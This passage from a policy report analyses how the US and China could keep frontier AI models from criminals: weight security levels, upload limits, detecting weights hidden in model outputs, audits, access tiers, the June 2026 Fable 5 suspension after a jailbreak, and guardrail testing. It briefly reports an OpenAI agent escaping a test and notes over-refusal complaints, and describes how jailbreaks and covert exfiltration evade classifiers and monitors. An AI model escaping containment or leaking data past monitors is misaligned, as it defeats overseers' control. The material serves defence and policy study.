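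Another Tsinghua scholar, Xiao (2026), likewise says in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that misuse by nonstate actors is perhaps the most promising area for early cooperation. She suggests that the governments identify kinds of infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities. Chan has modest expectations, and told The Straits Times in November that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future (*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

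### Using the delay to strengthen defences

If capable models will reach criminals in a few months, governments can use the time to make those models less useful to them. A flaw in a bank's software is useless to an attacker once the bank has repaired it, whichever model the attacker has. Anthropic followed this reasoning when it gave Mythos to selected organisations first. OpenAI has likewise limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, and in testing the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Developers of open models can do this too, as Z.ai did when it warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3 in August.

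Each country can strengthen its own defences without trusting the other, and both benefit when anyone fixes software they both use. Open models can also help defenders. Xiao notes that a Chinese open model helped contain an OpenAI agent that had escaped from a test in the summer. This is a reason not to restrict open models more than necessary.

How much a delay achieves depends on how fast people patch their systems. If they patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every two months, a quarter will still be vulnerable after 4 months and about 9% after 7, so the three extra months would remove nearly two-thirds of the remaining danger. But hospitals and small utilities often patch late or never, and attackers will concentrate on them. Stronger models will also find flaws that earlier ones missed, so defenders will need a similar delay each time.

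Defenders can do less about biological threats in a few months. Companies that make DNA can start screening their orders fairly quickly, but developing a vaccine and giving it to a population usually takes much longer than 7 months, and no one can fix the human body's vulnerability to a disease before that disease exists.

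## Rules on guarding model weights, and how far they can be checked

If the United States and China both kept their most dangerous models closed, each country's safety would depend partly on how well the other's companies guarded their weights. Neither government appears to have proposed rules for this, but company policies and technical studies already contain most of what would go into them.

### What a commitment could contain

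The two governments would first have to agree which models to cover. In June Anthropic (2026) proposed a framework for regulating advanced AI that includes a spending threshold of more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic adds that dangerous models may come to need less computing power to train, so a threshold based on what a model can do may eventually make more sense. A capability threshold also suits a protocol on nonstate actors better, because the danger of a gang getting hold of a model depends on whether it can, for example, break into a bank's systems, regardless of what it cost to develop. The definition would have to include modified versions, or a developer could shrink a covered model slightly and call it new.

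Models should also be able to drop off the list. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, points out that securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value once its developer has published it. Much the same is true once someone else has published an equally capable model.

A second clause would specify who may hold copies. RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Both leaks came through people who had received the weights legitimately. Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in early 2023, and someone posted it on a public forum about a week later. In January 2024 an employee of a Mistral customer leaked a model that Mistral had supplied. A list of approved holders would therefore have to cover customers and cloud companies as well as developers.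 Governments would be the hardest holders to include, because an army that runs a frontier model is unlikely to tell its rival where it keeps the weights.

The third clause would set a minimum standard of security for everyone on the list, and the fourth would require holders to report any loss of weights. Anthropic's framework classifies the unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a "Critical Safety Incident". In a bilateral version, the company would tell its own government, which would give the other country the information it needed to protect its banks and hospitals, such as what the model can do and roughly when the theft happened.

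The last clause would ban developers from publishing the weights of a covered model, or allow it only after agreed tests, because nobody can recall weights once they are public.

None of these clauses would cover know-how. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, the ideas behind a model are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can pass some of them on in a short conversation. A developer that obtained these ideas would still need chips and data to build its own model, so this gap matters more to the rivalry between the two countries than to stopping gangs.

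### RAND's five security levels

A security standard has to specify which attackers the defender should be able to stop. RAND consulted 32 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, including guessing passwords, bribing employees and staging armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strength of the attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
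|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees | Several people must approve sensitive access |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of security |
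| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Strong security in one area does not make up for weakness in another, because an attacker who cannot break the software may still find a forgotten backup or bribe an employee who is in debt.

The experts largely agreed about the measures for SL1 and SL2, differed over details at SL3, and disagreed about fundamentals at the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND concluded that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024. It also says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so negotiators who wanted to use SL3 in a protocol would have to turn it into requirements that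 an inspector could check.

Engineers have since begun to do this for the top level. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and skills years ahead of public knowledge. They would keep weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of machines that run only approved software. They want American laboratories to be able to choose SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and put it into effect within six months. The draft concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings and chips with the right security features.

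### What developers say they meet

Companies rarely disclose which of RAND's levels they have reached. In *Security*, a conference talk given in May 2025, Thiergart (2025) estimated from her contacts with the companies that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which falls short of SL2.

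Anthropic made one of the more specific public claims in the same month, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its own ASL-3 standard, which is meant to protect weights from sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. It described more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. Anthropic's scale is separate from RAND's, but ASL-3 and SL3 are aimed at much the same attackers. One difference is that ASL-3 is not meant to protect against employees secretly working for a government.

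In 2026 Anthropic moved its security plans into a public roadmap. It calls the roadmap's targets "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and promises to grade its own progress. Its Responsible Scaling Policy also contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, these include meeting RAND's security level 4 (SL4) and protecting against insiders up to and including the chief executive. If a company thinks a measure is necessary but will adopt it only if its competitors do, that is a fairly good argument for making the measure compulsory, at least domestically.

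Chinese developers have had less reason to describe how they guard weights, since they publish most of them. Security still matters for models they keep private, such as Alibaba's latest flagship, and for every model between the end of training and its release. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, joined OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to invest in protecting unreleased weights from hackers and insiders, but they did not say how much security would be enough. No Chinese developer appears to have publicly rated itself on RAND's scale. Chinese law sets five grades of protection for computer systems, based on the harm a breach would cause. RAND's levels depend on the attacker instead, so a Chinese system at grade three does not necessarily meet SL3.

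### Security against criminals and security against spies

The American and Chinese governments both want criminals kept away from each other's models, but neither wants the other's models to be safe from its own intelligence service. A protocol could therefore require roughly SL3, the security level meant to stop gangs and terrorists, and let each country decide whether to go higher.

Some Americans see the higher security levels as a way to do without an agreement. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that strong chip controls and very strong protection of weights might preserve the American lead, so that the United States could control frontier development through domestic law, at least for a while. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, presents SL5 as a national project to protect American AI. China would hardly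 help with a project intended to keep its spies out, and the United States would not help Chinese companies reach the same level.

SL3 measures would hinder spies somewhat. For example, requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights hinders a bribed employee, whether a gang or a foreign government paid the bribe. But the strongest states can by definition still get past SL3, so each government would lose little intelligence by letting the other reach that level.

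In practice, the threats from criminals and spies are harder to separate. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA, and within weeks the WannaCry attack had used one of them to disrupt British hospitals. An intelligence service that steals a model's weights might likewise lose them, and it would not admit to having them. A proxy supplied with a state's hacking tools could also defeat defences built to stop an ordinary gang.

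Criminal gangs are also becoming more capable, and Nevo expects AI models to strengthen attackers with few resources. If so, measures that stop a gang in 2026 may not stop one in 2028. A protocol that listed only specific measures would become outdated. It would last longer if it specified the kind of attacker the measures must stop and had experts revise them every year, though each revision would require a new negotiation.

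### Limiting the data that can leave

A frontier model is harder to steal than most documents because it is too large to send out in seconds. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggested in 2024 that a company could cap the total data leaving its machines, so that even an attacker with complete control of them could not remove the weights in a useful time.

A model with one trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each occupies about 1 terabyte. An intruder could send it over a 1-gigabit-per-second line in about 2.2 hours, and may finish before anyone notices. At 1 megabit per second, the transfer would take about 93 days, which gives the security team more time to find the intruder.

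An attacker can shorten this by compressing the weights. A company needs its compressed model to run quickly, but a thief can accept slow, awkward unpacking and so can shrink the file much further, perhaps by 16 to 100 times.

| Speed of outgoing line | Uncompressed | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 83 minutes | 13 minutes |
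| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 5.8 days | 22 hours |

The limit must also apply to the combined traffic on all lines. Ten servers, each limited to 1 megabit a second, can send out the uncompressed file in just over nine days if each sends a tenth of it.

The right speed limit for the line depends on how long the weights are worth keeping secret. If open models will match a closed one in 7 months, a thief gains nothing from a theft that takes longer than that. Making the theft take that long would require a total limit of about 0.43 megabits a second without compression, or about 0.027 megabits a second if the thief could compress the file to a sixteenth of its size.

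Such a limit is practical for a research team but not for a company with millions of customers. Models produce text in tokens, fragments of about four characters, so 1 megabit a second carries roughly 31,000 tokens a second, enough for about 600 people receiving 50 tokens a second each. The SL5 draft, which is designed for models used internally, keeps traffic within its limit by doing as much work as possible inside the enclave, for instance by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves.

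Companies that offer their models to the public need a different defence, because an attacker who controls a server can hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to limit this. A model picks each word partly at random, using random choices generated from a starting number called a seed. A second, separately protected machine that knows the seed can rerun the model and check whether it would have given nearly the same answer. Small differences between machines still leave a little room to hide data. In a test on a model with 30 billion parameters, the method cut the share of traffic that could carry hidden data to less than 0.5%.

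An attacker who could use all of 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic could send out a 1-terabyte model in about a day. An attacker limited to 0.5% of that traffic would get 5 gigabytes a day and need 200 days. Compressing the weights 16 times would cut this to less than two weeks, so the two defences work better with a third that catches intruders quickly. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a test that can raise an alarm after any response while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm low. Some attackers who hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token escaped notice for 250 responses. A leak that slow could be impractical for stealing a whole model, but it would still let out a small secret, such as a password.

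The advantage also disappears when the model is small. Thiergart and colleagues say their limit assumes a model much larger than the outputs that must leave. A model with 10 billion parameters could be sent out over the 1-megabit line in 22 hours. A network limit also can't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a memory card, which can hold 1 terabyte and is smaller than a postage stamp.

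RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits, which some considered extremely useful and others ineffective and damaging to legitimate work. Anthropic had only "preliminary" limits in May 2025. One advantage of output limits for a protocol is that an inspector could see a device on a cable and test how fast data passes through it, though the inspector would also have to establish that the building had no other cable.

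### What a fingerprint proves

A cryptographic fingerprint is a short string of characters calculated from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit fingerprint for a file of any size. Changing one weight produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. The fingerprint reveals practically nothing about the weights, so a developer can give it to a rival.

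Suppose a Chinese company declares a model and hands over its fingerprint. A year later, an inspector calculates the fingerprint of the model file stored on the company's machines. If the two fingerprints match, the company has not altered the file. The inspector has to do the calculation on equipment that both sides trust, because a computer the company controls could display the expected answer.

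Even after a match, the company could show inspectors one model and run another for customers. Scher and Thiergart propose a protected area inside the chip that reports which code and weights the chip is running, so that inspectors could compare the tested model with the deployed one. They warn that existing chips may not be secure enough to stop a determined state from faking the report. Rinberg and colleagues' replay method could give separate evidence, since answers from a different model would usually fail the comparison.

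Every exact copy of a model has the same fingerprint, so fingerprints cannot be used to count copies. They are also not much use for finding stolen copies, because a thief can avoid a match by changing one weight. Developers could instead mark each holder's copy with slight differences, so that a leaked file could be traced to its holder. Mistral's chief executive said that the model leaked in 2024 carried such a mark. A thief may be able to weaken the mark by training the model further, but would have to know it was there.

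### What an audit proves

Auditors could check much of an SL3 standard in person. They could watch two employees approve a request to copy weights, inspect the locks and compare the staff list with the list of people who have access. They could also hire hackers to attack the system. If the hackers fail in the time they have, that is useful evidence that the system would withstand gangs of similar skill, but weak evidence that it would withstand anyone better.

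Access logs have a similar weakness. They record copying done through the approved system, but a skilled intruder tries to avoid that system or erase the record. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, so a company can honestly pass an audit after its weights have been stolen. A rule requiring companies to report theft within three days would also have to count from the day of discovery, and a company that monitored its systems badly would have less to report.

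A foreign auditor who learned where the defences were weak could tell an intelligence service. Each government might prefer to audit its own companies and share only the result, but its rival would then have to trust that government instead of the companies. Independent auditors from a third country are a possible compromise, provided that the two governments can find a way to protect what the auditors learn.

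### Why nobody can count the copies

Suppose a nuclear store begins the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 15. According to the books, it should contain 105. If inspectors measure 97, 8 kilograms are missing, which the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as possibly enough for a bomb.

The same method would not reveal a secret copy of model weights. If a developer starts the year with ten copies, makes two and deletes one, inspectors should count eleven. They would still count eleven if somebody had secretly made a twelfth.

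Nuclear accounting is also imprecise. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its figures can be off by up to 80 kilograms, ten times the amount that worries inspectors. Accounting also covers only what a state declares. Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and they learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. But nuclear material has to be produced, so inspectors can sometimes estimate how much a state could have made. When South Africa gave up its bombs, they estimated its uranium production from the operating records of its enrichment plant and compared the result with what it had declared. Inspectors could not make such an estimate for model weights, because a developer needs only a disk and a few hours to make another copy.

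A copy of a model's weights on a disk consumes no power and, once encrypted, looks like random data. The copy is easier to notice when someone runs it, but running it may take only one machine. The eight Nvidia H200 chips in a standard server have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold a 1-terabyte model. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six largely independent ways of checking how states use AI chips, but only for uses involving thousands of chips for several months. Such checks would suit a rule on training but would miss a gang with one server.

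Three of their methods rely on people instead of equipment: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. These could work against secret copies, and governments could use them without new technology. Baker and colleagues caution that the value of whistleblowers depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. Whistleblowers are therefore probably more likely to expose a secret data centre, which needs hundreds of people, than a copied file, which a single administrator may be able to make.

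Developers might be able to make copies of the weights useless without approved chips, which inspectors could count. Under the SL5 draft, weights travel in encrypted form and only approved chips, which store the keys, can decrypt them, so a thief who took the file could not read it. Current chips do not fully meet this requirement. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend partly on the security of the computer they are attached to, and their makers do not promise protection against physical attack. A more basic difficulty for a rival who wants proof is that the developer controls the keys, so encryption that protects against thieves would not stop the developer from cheating.

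Rules on guarding weights are easier to check for models that have not yet been trained, because inspectors cannot rule out copies made before they arrived. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping weights inside one data centre with strong security and monitoring it closely. If inspectors watched the only outgoing data line and searched everyone who left from the first day of training, it would be hard to take out a copy secretly. The check would still depend on thorough searches and accurate building plans. Neither government seems likely, however, to let the other's inspectors into its best laboratory at the start of a training run.

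### Which clauses each side could check

| Clause | What a rival could establish | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No release of covered models | Whether the weights are openly available | Verifiable, but only after release |
| Which models are covered | Whether a declared model meets the threshold, but not whether an undeclared one exists | Partly verifiable |
| Minimum security standard | Whether the procedures and devices are in place during a visit | Partly verifiable |
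| Duty to report loss | Whether the developer had reported a theft that later came to light | Mostly trust |
| Limits on who holds copies | Whether approved holders have the declared file, but not whether anyone else does | Trust |

Relying on trust matters less for clauses that both sides already want to follow. A company that has spent billions on a model wants to keep it from gangs, so its rival mainly has to trust its competence. Trust matters more for the duty to report loss, because a company that has been robbed may want to hide the theft from its customers and its government. It also matters more for the limit on who may hold the weights, because a government may want a secret copy for its own agencies or for a proxy.

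Holding each country responsible for any of its models that a gang obtained would avoid the need to count copies, and marking copies would help show where a stolen file came from. But a company that expected punishment for losing its weights would have a strong reason to hide the loss, and the other country would lose the weeks it needed to repair its software. A protocol would therefore do better to penalise concealment more heavily than loss.

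## Rules on who may use a hosted model, and how far they can be checked

Keeping criminals away from a hosted model depends on how well its provider chooses and supervises customers. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic built controls to limit the use of their models for hacking, and these controls are a good guide to what a protocol could require.

### From opening an account to losing it

In February OpenAI started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, with automated identity checks for individuals and less restricted models for a few organisations. In April it added higher tiers for people who could show they worked in defending computer systems. Those in the highest tier got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained for security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's approach at the time, which was to give Mythos to only about 40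 organisations. OpenAI's method can reach small firms and independent researchers, but the company has to judge far more applicants, any of whom may be lying.

An identity check doesn't show what someone will do with a model, so OpenAI also considers the intended use, the risk, and how much the applicant could contribute to computer security in general. Because approved accounts are worth stealing, OpenAI wanted phishing-resistant sign-in methods for GPT-5.5, though organisations could simply attest that they had them.

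In August OpenAI divided the programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes Daybreak Blue as being for defensive work such as finding vulnerabilities, analysing malware and checking repairs, while Daybreak Red also covers offensive tasks. Ordinary customers get OpenAI's general models with standard safeguards and cannot use the specialised ones. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were complaining at the time that frontier models refused too many of their requests.

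A company can sell one model with different limits, as Anthropic does with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both have the same weights, but Fable 5 has many more safeguards, mainly classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read a conversation and stop the model from answering dangerous requests. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 should always refuse to write ransomware or help sabotage a power station. It should also refuse work that both attackers and security professionals do, such as turning a software flaw into a working attack, until the company can better limit such work to people it trusts. For this kind of work, Anthropic says, what matters is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Routine repairs and debugging should be allowed. The company deliberately blocks many harmless requests as well, so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

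A careful attacker can spread a plan over many conversations that each look harmless, so providers also search past use for patterns. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards. A provider can close an abuser's account within seconds of finding it, but this achieves little if the same person can soon open another.

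China is stricter about identity. Chinese phone companies register numbers to named people, and Chinese chatbots usually ask users for a phone number. Under rules on generative AI in force since August 2023, a provider that finds a user breaking the law must warn the user, limit functions or end the service, and must also keep records and tell the authorities. The rules cover only services offered to the public in China, so they do not protect foreigners from a gang that uses a service sold only abroad. They also have no tiers of access that let approved specialists use more dangerous functions. MacCarthy notes that China already reviews models before release to control their output, and thinks it could easily adapt the review to safety.

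### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Only a few trusted partners had access to Mythos 5 at the time. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs an export licence in a particular case. According to Just Security, such letters usually concern named parties that may be involved in weapons programmes, and none had previously been as broad.

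Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak. It later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

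On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number at about 100. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new classifier now blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also stops more harmless programming requests. The company promised the government early access to powerful future models, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, report that Anthropic mainly had to satisfy White House officials that bad actors could not easily get round the guardrails.

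Most of the technical account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in describing the jailbreak as minor. Anthropic says every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration of an attack.

A jailbreak of any severity works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. The order, as written, shut out Anthropic's foreign engineers but would have left an American gang free to use the model. It makes more sense as a measure against a rival state, and MacCarthy says officials suspected, in part, that entities in China would use American models to attack US infrastructure. A rule against nonstate actors would depend on what customers do and who has authorised it. Nationality is a poor substitute for those criteria and is also hard to check. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude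 Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the order also affected companies whose software sends requests to the models automatically.

It is also uncertain whether the department had the power to give the order. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that the letter required a licence for the models themselves, even though the department's own guidance says that potential access to controlled technology does not count as releasing it. If a court agreed, Washington would need a different legal basis to keep a promise to China about who may use American models.

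The order affected other companies and countries too. At the government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration had approved. MacCarthy expects that it will be harder to persuade other countries to give up Chinese models now that they have seen American ones become unavailable overnight. If he is right, excluding foreigners from hosted American models will lead some of them to use open models, which no provider can monitor.

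### Rented chips and copied answers

The chip rule that took effect in November also depends on where a customer comes from. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide too much computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country, or to that company's foreign subsidiary. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined power. That is about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

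The rule closes a gap in the controls on Chinese companies. The Commerce Department had advised that export rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The new rule also covers a customer that trains or provides models for a restricted company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

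The limit does little to stop criminals. An eight-chip server that can run a trillion-parameter model uses only about 1% of the permitted amount, so a gang could rent several without coming near the limit. The customer checks might be more useful. A supplier is expected to keep records of how a data centre establishes who owns its customers, and a centre that knows the owners could also check their names against a list of known criminals.

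The Commerce Department says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who is offering China a protocol, therefore leads a department that was tightening controls on Chinese companies. On 20 November he told CNBC that remote access "has been curtailed" and that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, The Straits Times reported. Chinese officials could reasonably see the protocol and the controls as parts of one policy.

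American complaints about distillation also concern Chinese companies much more than gangs. The White House made such complaints in its April memo, and according to MacCarthy, the State Department has told embassies to publicise the dangers of Chinese models. A company copying a model can learn from answers to harmless questions, which a classifier for malware requests would allow. If it sends 40 questions a day from each of 20,000 accounts, it collects 24 million answers in 30 days without any account looking very busy. To detect this, the provider has to look for what the accounts have in common, such as payment details or timing.

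China cannot easily check an accusation of distillation because the American provider holds the records. The provider may refuse to publish them, since doing so would show copiers how it detects distillation. Some suspicious traffic may be innocent, because the intermediaries that Chinese researchers use may serve many people at once. Even a well-supported accusation would be about a dispute between companies. A clause against distillation would also mainly benefit the country whose models are worth copying.

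| Measure | Who cannot get access | How a gang could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| June order, as written | Foreign nationals | Use an American member's account |
| November chip rule | Chinese companies renting more than about 750 chips | Rent a few servers |
| Limits on distillation | Developers collecting answers in bulk | Ask for help with a single attack |
| Cyber tiers | Anyone without the company's approval | Lie on the application or steal a login |

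The cyber tiers are the closest of these to what a protocol on nonstate actors needs, but rivalry affects them too. Chinese banks had no access to Mythos, so they had to wait for others to find flaws in the software they used. The United States could offer a few Chinese banks and hospitals access to a restricted model. This would barely reduce the US lead if the provider watched for bulk copying, and the provider could end the access immediately. The United States would have to accept the risk that a bank would share its login with Chinese intelligence.

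### Common guardrails

Even if one company screens its users well, criminals may just switch to another. Kyle Chan calls this "safety arbitrage" in the Brookings collection, and he proposes common guidelines to limit what models in both countries produce for cyber attacks and for chemical and biological weapons.

Suppose an American model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and an equally capable Chinese one refuses 60%. Raising the American figure to 99.9% would hardly hinder a gang that can use either. If the Chinese model is several months behind, the gang must choose between the more capable model and the one that refuses less, so the American guardrails do some good even without equally strict Chinese ones, though less as the lead shrinks.

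Anthropic's rules show how one lax provider can affect the rest. Fable 5 is meant to refuse to find vulnerabilities unless other widely available models can find them, in which case Anthropic thinks it better to let defenders use Fable 5 too. This makes sense for a single company, but if every company followed it, the most permissive one would decide what all the others allowed. Shared guidelines would have to name the forbidden functions outright, as Anthropic does for ransomware.

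The two governments would also need to agree on which failures matter. Anthropic has drafted a scale that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it requires and how easily criminals could learn of it. A jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, before the flaw was public, would have rated as serious. Today it would score 0, because ordinary scanners find the flaw. An American and a Chinese official could therefore score the same jailbreak differently if they disagreed about which tools attackers already had.

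Chan wants the governments to share information on abusers, which could include their prompts, the models' answers, patterns of behaviour and the abusers' probable aims. A person whom OpenAI bans may open an account with a Chinese provider, which would know nothing about them without this sharing. Chan notes that the two countries have already cooperated to a limited degree on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs.

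Such an exchange would need narrow limits. A prompt that worked could be reused in an attack, so describing it may be safer than sharing it. China's idea of misuse includes political speech, and American companies would not want to help it identify dissidents. The governments could restrict the exchange to a short list of crimes that both prosecute, such as ransomware and attempts to make biological weapons. Neither could tell whether the other had shared everything it knew, although each could check whether the names it received led to real offenders.

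### What tests from outside can establish

A rival state can test the guardrails on a public model for itself, which it cannot do with a limit on copies of the weights. It can open an account, send requests that the model should refuse and count how many the model answers. The developer does not have to reveal its weights or admit an inspector.

Suppose the two governments agree on a large pool of dangerous requests, and the model wrongly answers a share *p* of them. If a tester draws *n* requests at random, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 tests, this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. So if the model passes all 300 tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. When there are no failures, this upper limit is roughly 3/*n*. If the model failed 3 of the 300 tests, the tester could say only that the rate was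 below about 2.6%, with the same confidence.

An attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. The last column of this table shows how many independent tries would give an even chance of at least one success if the failure rate were at the limit.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Tries for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | about 7 |
| 300 | 1% | about 70 |
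| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 700 |

If a guardrail fails 1% of the time, an attacker who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one success. If the provider closes each account after ten tries, the attacker needs 30 accounts to try 300 times. Making accounts harder to open therefore makes the guardrail more effective, even if the model refuses as often as before.

These figures still overstate the guardrail's strength, because a determined attacker rewords requests after each refusal and keeps whatever works, rather than choosing them at random. Suppose that one wording in 10,000 gets past the classifiers. Three hundred random tests would have a 97% chance of missing it, but a criminal who finds or buys it may be able to use it every time. The 1% limit applies to the average request in the agreed pool, so it does not limit how often the best available jailbreak would succeed.

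Testers who look for weaknesses provide better evidence about such attackers. Before Fable 5's release, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous functions. Anthropic still expects that someone will probably find one eventually.

For even a modest random test, the tester must keep its requests and accounts secret from the provider, which could otherwise train the model to refuse those requests or apply stricter safeguards to those accounts. Providers also adjust their classifiers, so a result may not hold a few months later. American companies bar users in China and try to catch people who ask for malware, so an official Chinese tester would need their permission or would have to evade these controls as a criminal would. An American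 tester would have to check both the version of a Chinese model used in China and the one sold abroad, because their guardrails may differ.

A protocol could allow each government a fixed number of unannounced tests and require it to report any successful jailbreak to the developer promptly. Three hundred answers, for example, would be of little use for distillation. But the testing government would know about a jailbreak before the developer did, and its intelligence service might want to use it before anyone reported it.

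A rival could test some of the other controls in a similar way, for example by applying for an account with false documents or measuring how long a provider takes to close an openly abusive account. A few such attempts could expose a careless provider, but they would be weak evidence of how it handles a skilled criminal.

### Versions that outsiders cannot test

A Chinese tester who found that Fable 5 refused every dangerous request would learn nothing about who can use Mythos 5, which has the same abilities and fewer safeguards. The tester also could not examine the specialised models in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, or any version a company keeps for its staff or supplies to an army or intelligence service. Chinese companies and government agencies could have similar versions of their own.

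If a government gave a proxy an account on a less restricted version of a model, the public version would still pass every test. The protocol could require each country to declare such versions and say roughly how many organisations use them. Companies sometimes publish this already, as Anthropic did for Mythos. The other country could compare the declarations with public announcements and intelligence, but could not be sure they were complete.

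The best evidence of a secret arrangement between a government and a gang might be an attack that no public model could have helped carry out. Investigators would still have to establish whether the government gave the gang an account or the gang stole an approved customer's login.

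## Which arms-control verification methods work for AI

The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other and kept their weapons secret, yet they agreed on ways to check limits on those weapons. Governments have since used declarations, satellites, inspections, seals and cameras, accounting for materials, informants, and commissions that settle disputes. Each method has some counterpart in AI, but these counterparts mostly check chips and data centres, while the protocol Bessent announced in May concerned who gets hold of models.

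Most experience with arms-control verification comes from four arrangements. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards to check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to bombs. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons, and an organisation in The Hague inspects member states.

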